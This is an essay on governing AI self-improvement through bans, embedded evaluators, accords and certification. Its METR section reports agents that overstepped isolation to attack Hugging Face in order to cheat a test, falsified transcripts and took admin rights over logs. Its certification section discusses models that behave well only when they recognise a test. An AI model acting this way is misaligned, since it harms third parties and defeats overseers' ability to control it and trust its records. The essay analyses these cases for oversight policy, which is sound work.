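Opponents of a ban object that lawmakers cannot define what they want to forbid. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, partly answers them with a draft definition. It would cover an internal model that, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, as Fist and colleagues quote it. That wording may be good enough for a reporting duty, where applying it too widely would produce unnecessary reports. Under a criminal ban, the same vagueness could put somebody in prison or stop harmless research. A legislature could write a narrower offence around permissions, for example by forbidding a laboratory to let a model start a large training run and approve the result without a person. Prosecutors could prove a violation from access records. But companies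 would look for arrangements just outside the definition, and an agency would have to keep updating it.

Reason's complaint about criminalising today's AI applies most strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill, because its precursor clause covers systems regardless of what their owners do with them. Khanna's criminal penalties target narrower conduct, such as switching off a log or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. These are deliberate acts of the kind prosecutors often rely on in other dangerous industries. His ban on self-improvement could still cover current practice if the agency interpreted it broadly. Legislators could give companies time to apply for approval before the ban took effect, but the riskiest work would then stay legal for longer.

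A ban could also deprive safety researchers of some of their best tools. Claude agents beat two human researchers on an alignment problem within days, and a laboratory without such agents would do the same work more slowly. Supporters of a ban can reply that safety researchers would also have more time, and that the models they study would change less quickly. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much of the work needs the newest model. If last year's agents can do most of it, a ban that leaves older models available would do little harm to safety research. Otherwise, the exemption for safety work becomes essential, and so does checking that laboratories do not abuse it.

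The hardest objection is that rivals could catch up, and Amodei fears that a pause would hand the lead to an authoritarian state. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait would fit inside that lead, but the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for mostly would not. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that America is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts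 without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The two sides differ less about competition than about how long the safety problem will take to solve. A delay that fits inside the American lead would be acceptable to someone who expects a solution within a year but not to someone who expects it to take ten.

Competition between domestic laboratories creates a smaller version of the same problem. A federal law could solve it by binding them all, but voluntary limits cannot. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each laboratory work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster unless it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is reasonable for any one company, but laboratories tend to think themselves more careful than their rivals, so several could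 invoke it at the same time.

### What made the nuclear test ban enforceable

Governments have banned a step in weapons development before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would forbid them everywhere. Like a ban on self-improvement, a test ban lets states keep what they have but makes it harder to develop something better, because few governments would rely on an untested advanced warhead.

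Outsiders can detect a nuclear test. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock shakes the ground about as much as a magnitude 4 earthquake, but it produces a different mixture of seismic waves because it pushes outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault. The 1996 treaty's monitoring network, designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, also monitors sound in the oceans and the atmosphere and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. When North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, seismometers around the world recorded the explosion, although its yield was probably below a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test.

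In 1963 the negotiators banned the tests they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 then limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Its history is a warning for anyone designing a speed limit. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, based on the strength of seismic signals. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion looked larger there. In 1988 each country sent scientists to measure an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 the treaty entered into force with stronger verification.

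Self-improving AI gives off no comparable signal. From outside, a data centre where agents are redesigning their successor looks much like one serving customers, and it may use the same amount of power. The work also continues for months, so instruments have no single event to detect. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI and cited the treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, Scientific American reports. Under the 1987 treaty, each side stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants, where they could check vehicles large enough to carry a forbidden missile. A new AI model, by contrast, can leave a laboratory over a cable, or stay inside and start work on the next model. The main records of what it did there are the laboratory's own logs.

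## Inspectors inside frontier laboratories

If the main records of self-improvement are a laboratory's own logs, somebody from outside has to read them there. Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release and have seen little of how the company made it or used it before then. An embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's, would see much more. Anthropic has let a small team work this way since the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI has promised to do the same.

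### What an inspector would need

| Access to | What the evaluator could check |
|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the model under test is the one in use, and what it can do after further training |
| Training pipeline | Which data, tasks and graders shaped the model, and whether there are undeclared training runs |
| Internal deployment | Which models staff and agents use, for what work and with what permissions |
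| Logs | What the models did |
| Incident records | Which failures the company noticed, how it explained them and what it changed |
| Staff | Whether daily practice matches the written procedures |
| The public | Without a right to publish, nobody else learns the answers |

Evaluators rarely need to take away a copy of the weights, which would be a security risk. They can usually run and retrain the model on the company's machines, and compare the digital fingerprints of the tested file and the one in use to confirm that they match. Retraining helps because a model may do worse on a test than it could, and a little training on similar tasks can reveal abilities that the first test missed.

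Only an insider could check a promise like Anthropic's to wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research. An evaluator would find out when the company saved each version of the model and which accounts and programs used it. They would read a sample of the sessions to see whether the work was safety research, then ask engineers how they spent the 14 days.

They could also account for chip time, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 33.6 million chip-hours in 14 days. If the recorded jobs add up to 97% of that, about a million chip-hours are unaccounted for. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, that is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is little by frontier standards but enough for a lot of post-training. Idle chips and crashed jobs would explain part of the gap, so the evaluator would have to learn what losses are normal.

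METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). In a separate exercise, METR reports, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that a tester with only the finished model could not have looked for.

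### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research on a separate assessment of how the models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the findings and the investigators' working conditions in unusual detail.

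Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied datasets at their request. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they noted that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

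The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which contributed to the incident.

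The investigators could not settle several other questions. OpenAI had excluded some of them, including earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems by agents, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The report therefore describes much of what the agents did, but does not establish whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

The records were also incomplete and possibly unreliable. METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the relevant agent activity. Agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts reviewed contained false entries, all small and easy to spot. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully deleting records afterwards, but they could not rule it out. By the time OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held them. Nuclear inspectors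 use seals because a plant's operator might tamper with a container. In an AI laboratory, the models might tamper with records as well as the operator, so an inspector would want logs stored where no model can reach them.

The volume of text was also a problem. Most transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them all. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. These reviewing agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents under review. METR saw no sign that they lied about what they read, but was not confident that it would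 have caught them if they had.

METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. It acknowledged that this concern had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version.

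The inquiry achieved a lot in six days, but it was a weak substitute for having an inspector already on site in early July. After OpenAI first disclosed the attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The promises of September 2026

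In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step at once. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei considered this the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

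Altman called it a "great idea" on social media and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei's version would give the evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with a letter setting out conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the coalition wants evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors, and to be able to speak to the board, publish their results, and work without fear of coercion or retaliation. It also wants each laboratory to host several evaluators with different specialities and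 points of view. The coalition's members hope to do this work themselves, so they have an interest in generous terms, but a critic of the industry would probably ask for much the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team had six members, who worked on company equipment in Anthropic's offices and had access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

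The update also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It also admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

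The table separates what had happened by early December from what companies had only promised or planned.

| Commitment | Status |
|---|---|
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Begun; announced on 15 October |
| SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators | Anthropic says it is working with both |
| Hugging Face as an evaluator | Early discussions |
| $1 billion each from Anthropic and Accenture | Expected over five years |
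| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised by Altman |
| Embedded evaluators at Microsoft | Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports the idea |
| Proposal on how governments could support evaluators | Anthropic's target is 15 December |
| Federal law requiring evaluators at every frontier company | Proposed by Amodei |

METR's two reports of 5 November on Anthropic came from an assessment that ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). The assessment began a month before Amodei's essay, so the reports don't quite count as the first results of this commitment.

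### Who gets to see the evidence

For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

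The arrangement still let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Without that comparison, the public would not have learned how close the company was to its twofold threshold. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording.

But readers have to take METR's word for most of the evidence. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf a week later, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes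 it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

Anthropic's worry is serious even on safety grounds alone, because a published method for speeding up AI research would help every laboratory, including the careless ones. Byrne's distinction addresses much of that worry, and older inspectorates already rely on it. A bank examiner's report is kept secret from the public, but the regulator that employs the examiner reads all of it and can act on it. METR reports to no such regulator. It can publish only what Anthropic allows, and if a redaction hides something alarming, no official has a right to see it.

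### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September does not fill this gap. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Its official name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

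1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
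4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

Banks have organised themselves in a similar way for decades. The design is sensible, and its first layer covers training as well as release, so it reaches models the public never sees. It is weakest when the layers disagree with management. An external auditor who finds a dangerous fault a day before a launch can tell the board's committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. A determined committee might delay the launch, but the design gives no regulator or outside evaluator the power to stop it.

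The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety. A company could abandon the third layer next year without breaking any law, though it might face consequences for breaking its word to the president.

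### Reactors, banks and the IAEA

Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. American nuclear plants also have inspectors who work on site, whereas IAEA inspectors visit, check a declaration and leave.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s, and extended the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The inspectors work at the plant every day, walking through the control room, watching maintenance and reading the operator's reports of faults. NRC rules give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, so nuclear regulation has long included "employee-like access". The plant must also give them a free office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

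Teams of federal examiners work on site at the largest American banks for much of the year. The law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

| | IAEA inspectors | Resident inspectors at US reactors | US bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Material and places named in agreements with the state | The whole plant, at any time | All the bank's affairs | Similar to internal risk assessors |
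| Who chooses them | The agency, though a state may reject individuals | The NRC | The regulator | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Member states | The NRC, largely from compulsory fees on the industry | The regulator, often from compulsory fees on banks | METR takes no fee for assessments, but accepts free use of models |
| Who reads the full findings | The agency | The NRC, which publishes most reports | The regulator | METR and Anthropic |
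| What can follow | Referral to the UN Security Council | Fines, or an order to shut down | Fines, dismissal of managers, closure | Publication, with redactions |
| Who can end the access | The state, by breaking or leaving its agreement | Nobody at the plant | Nobody at the bank | Anthropic |

Industry fees also fund much of the work of bank and reactor inspectors. But a company must pay the fees even after a bad report, and it cannot hire a more lenient inspector. Even a right to reject individual inspectors can weaken inspections. In September 2023 Iran barred several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced people there, while remaining formally under safeguards.

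None of these precedents guarantees safety. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and a few months earlier it had let the operator postpone a shutdown for the checks that found the hole. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

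In both cases the regulator had all the legal power it needed and was slow to use it. Evaluators embedded in AI laboratories lack that power, so they could see a disaster coming and do little except publish their findings. Publication puts pressure on a company that is selling shares or trying to win over regulators, but it works slowly, as the delay over Anthropic's mid-July models showed.

### Secrets, security and the evaluator's own privacy

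Each inspector with access to a laboratory's systems is another target for spies, so a frontier company can reasonably insist on background checks, locked-down laptops and a ban on copying weights. Nuclear plants impose similar conditions on resident inspectors, who must follow site security rules like everyone else.

The company may also be able to watch its inspectors. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most research on access has focused on protecting the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's. If a developer learns the questions in a test, it can train the model to answer them. If METR's staff use Anthropic's laptops and tools to search its logs, Anthropic could in principle see which incident interests them before they ask about it. IAEA inspectors use the agency's own seals and send samples to its own laboratories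 for this reason. An AI evaluator might keep test questions on separate machines and choose some records at random, so that those choices don't reveal what it is investigating.

Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can learn from one another. A METR employee who sees a dangerous training method at Anthropic presumably cannot warn OpenAI about it. If each laboratory has its own evaluators under its own agreement, the same accident may have to happen several times before anyone outside connects the cases. A public inspectorate could pass on a warning without naming the company, as aviation and nuclear regulators often do.

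### Too few inspectors and unfinished tests

Anthropic's team of six is small for a company whose agents produce most of its code. By comparison, the IAEA has about 275 inspectors, and few of its methods change from month to month.

Qualified people may be harder to find than money. The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest comes to $400 million a year, more than twice the IAEA's regular safeguards budget. Governments are planning on a smaller scale. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. But a good evaluator needs to understand how laboratories train frontier models, and most people who do can earn far more by working for a laboratory.

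Experts would still disagree about how to run the tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She also pointed to the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. A weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one, so a test of the model alone may miss what the company's agents can do, but assessing complete agents is expensive.

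The evidence evaluators depend on may also be getting worse. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

AI evaluators often cannot estimate the chance that a test has missed something, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh a sample twice and expect the same result to within a known error. This is a reason to limit what AI inspections are expected to certify. An evaluator can say with some confidence that a company kept its logs, waited 14 days, or told its board about an incident, but a finding that the model is safe would rest on much weaker science. METR made a similar distinction in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was objecting to the quality of the argument, which an outsider can judge even when the underlying risk is uncertain.

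### Companies that choose their own inspectors

Four days after Amodei's essay, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it lacks independence, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some laboratory staff. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. SE Gyges finds the comparison with bank supervision so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

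*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is an attack from within the AI safety movement, motivated by a wish to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. It argues that evaluations, one of the movement's favourite projects, have ended up helping the AI companies. This could happen because a company with evaluators in its office can tell legislators that somebody is already watching, even if the evaluators can't stop anything.

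Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fees, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do its most important work. Accenture is further from the standard. It helps businesses deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to do so with Claude, so a critical report could embarrass a supplier whose products it sells.

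The best reply is that METR has publicly disputed parts of two Anthropic risk reports and disclosed how much evidence was missing from its own, which a captive inspector probably would not have done. Defenders can add that no government has an inspectorate with METR's skills, so the practical choice for 2026 was between a flawed check and none. The experience will also help legislators write a law, because they will know which records matter and how companies resist inspection.

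That is a better defense of METR's conduct than of the system. An evaluator may behave well for years because nothing has yet made the company want to remove it. If it then reported a finding that threatened a major launch or a share sale, it would depend on the goodwill of the company it was accusing. Another company could also read METR's reports and hire a more lenient evaluator.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses the inspector matters a great deal. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared this system with one in which auditors were assigned at random, drew a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that somebody would repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the old rules routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit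 when the true figure was higher. Those under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A model's alignment is harder to measure than smoke, so repeat measurements would be harder to arrange in AI. The other changes need no new science. A government could charge every frontier laboratory a fee, assign METR, Accenture or another qualified inspector, and make it illegal for the laboratory to refuse them entry.

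## Certifying and licensing models and developers

Even an honest inspector needs a standard to judge by and an authority that can act on the result. Certification provides the standard, and licensing gives the authority its power by making an activity illegal until the authority permits it. A government can also require a certificate but let the company ignore a bad result, as some current American proposals do.

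### What can be certified

| Certified | What the certificate would state | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model | This version, with these safeguards, passed set tests | Later versions, and uses nobody tested |
| A developer | The company has adequate safety procedures and follows them | A dangerous model that good procedures failed to catch |
| A data centre | Its security meets a standard and its operator declares large training runs | What the models trained there can do |
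| A country | Its laws and regulators meet an international standard | Companies that break the law, and secret state projects |

Aviation regulators certify several of these things at once. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, then a production certificate for the factory's ability to build copies of it (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). A laboratory can copy a model perfectly, so an AI regulator would hardly need the production certificate. But airliners fly for decades with few design changes, while laboratories retrain their models every few months, so a model's type certificate would soon cover a version no longer in use. A developer's certificate would last longer because procedures change less often than models do.

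*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying countries, an approach it calls jurisdictional certification. States would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards and check whether each state's laws and regulators met them. Certifying companies and models would remain the job of national regulators. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting AI chips to those states. A state might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate.

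This is roughly how governments handle foreign airlines. The FAA rates other countries' aviation regulators, and it downgraded Mexico's in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023, even if their planes were perfectly safe. The airlines therefore had a strong reason to press their government to fix its regulator.

Certifying countries requires far fewer international inspectors than examining every laboratory, and companies reveal their secrets only to their own government. But while a customs officer can see which airline owns a plane, they cannot see whether an uncertified model helped design a car. Trade pressure also works best on small economies, whereas the leading laboratories are in the United States and China. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI, so a certified country could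 still run a military project that no one outside had examined.

### How a reactor gets its licence

An American company has traditionally needed two permissions from the NRC for a nuclear reactor, one to build it and one to operate it. The company submits a safety analysis that describes the plant, lists the accidents it must survive, such as a broken coolant pipe or an earthquake, and calculates what would happen in each. NRC staff question the analysis and repeat some of the calculations. British regulators use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company has to make this case, and it cannot run the reactor if the evidence is missing.

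The NRC also has numerical safety goals, which guide its decisions but are not legal limits. Under a policy it adopted in 1986, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, or about one chance in two million a year. In practice, engineers use a simpler target of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

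To estimate such a small number, engineers break an accident into steps. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years, each of its two backup generators fails one time in 50, and staff fail to restore power in time one time in ten. If these failures are independent, core damage by this route happens once in 30 × 50 × 50 × 10 = 750,000 years. Now suppose that one power loss in 500 has a cause that also disables both generators. Core damage then happens once in 125,000 years, or six times as often. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the generators.

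The record has been worse than the target. Five reactors at large power stations have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Many of the world's reactors are old or were built under weaker rules than today's, but the comparison still shows that a careful calculation can be far from the actual accident rate.

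An AI developer could try the same method, estimating the chance that a model attempts something harmful, that the monitoring program misses it, and that the security around the model fails to contain it. But engineers can estimate that a generator fails one time in 50 because they have records of thousands of generators, and nobody has comparable records for a new model. The three events also may not be independent. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, or was trained on the same data, the two may make the same mistakes.

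So far, developers have relied on less exact arguments. The easiest to make is that a model is not capable of the harm in question, which a good test can support. As models improve, developers can no longer argue this and have to argue instead that their safeguards would hold or that the model would not attempt the harm. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that requiring safety tests before release would work at all. His reasons are that the risks are broad, people can use a model in many ways and the technology moves quickly.

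### What a clean test record proves

A certifier who cannot calculate a failure rate from the parts can run the whole system many times and count failures. If a model fails with probability *p* on each task, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the certifier needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

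(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*

The number 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05. The table applies the rule, with an assumed cost of $10 a trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 billion |

If the model fails once during the trials, the certifier needs about 4.7 million trials to support the one-in-a-million claim. Tasks that take an agent hours would cost much more than $10 each.

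A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. At that rate, a model given 100 million tasks a day will fail about 100 times daily. That may be tolerable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is working instructions for a biological weapon. As a general rule, to show that a model will probably fail less than once in a year of normal use, a certifier needs three years' worth of that use without a failure.

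Reactors could not pass such a test either. It would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, more than the industry's whole history, to show from experience alone that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Regulators can license reactors because engineers understand the parts well enough to calculate the risk. Regulators certify aircraft on the same basis, and designers must show that a catastrophic failure is likely less than about once in a billion flying hours.

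The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A similar assumption failed for millions of Volkswagen diesel cars, as came to light in 2015. Their software detected the official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then, so the cars had valid certificates but broke the limits on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, because frontier models can often detect that a task is artificial.

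Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of three million trials without a failure, only 30,000 show how it normally behaves, and they support a failure rate below one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises every test, the trials set no upper limit on its normal failure rate, and the certifier doesn't know what share of the tests it recognises.

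Real use may differ from the trials even when the model is not reacting to the test. Three million prompts made by rewording a thousand scenarios are closer to a thousand trials than to three million. Attackers also deliberately search for the rare prompt that gets past the safeguards, and after one of them finds it, thousands of others can copy it.

Certifiers can reduce these problems by replaying tasks from real customers, hiding the signs of a test and monitoring the model after release. One clear failure is also enough to show that a model is dangerous. A sensible certificate would therefore make a narrow claim, for example that a named team with full access spent six weeks trying to get help with a bioweapon from this version of the model and failed. It would also have an expiry date. A regulator could act on such a certificate, but it would fall far short of showing that the model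 meets a numerical risk goal.

### The laws in force

Neither the European Union nor any American state requires a licence to train or release a general-purpose model. Their laws on such models mostly require developers to write down their safety procedures, follow them and report accidents.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to publish a report with each new model. Those with revenues above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois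 has since enacted a similar law. In all these states the developer does the testing, and nobody can block a release in advance.

Stricter bills have failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the states had enacted only the more modest proposals, which mirrored what the industry already did.

The EU AI Act gives regulators more power. Developers of the largest models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies still do not need the Commission's approval before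 releasing a model.

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies in December over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Lawyers dispute whether the act applies, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that their agents were taking part in internal tests, and the Commission could reply that tests which reach other firms' computers are taking place in real-world conditions. If the companies won, the act would do little to regulate a model before its release.

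### American refusals without a licensing law

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal evaluations of frontier models. Koonin points out that the order explicitly rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing. The order also requires agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the models' abilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

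The same month, the government took two Anthropic models off the market anyway, citing a way to bypass the safeguards of one, Claude Fable 5. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers worldwide to be sure of complying with the directive. The company disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The models were still offline in late June, while the two sides discussed how to judge such flaws in future.

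*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), states that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the June case as an example of the uncertainty that governments and developers face without a clear statute. When the criteria are unspecified, a company cannot know in advance what standard it must meet, and the public cannot tell whether the government has treated its rivals the same way. By the summer of 2026, American developers already faced the possibility of refusal, although opponents of licensing often compare it with a free market.

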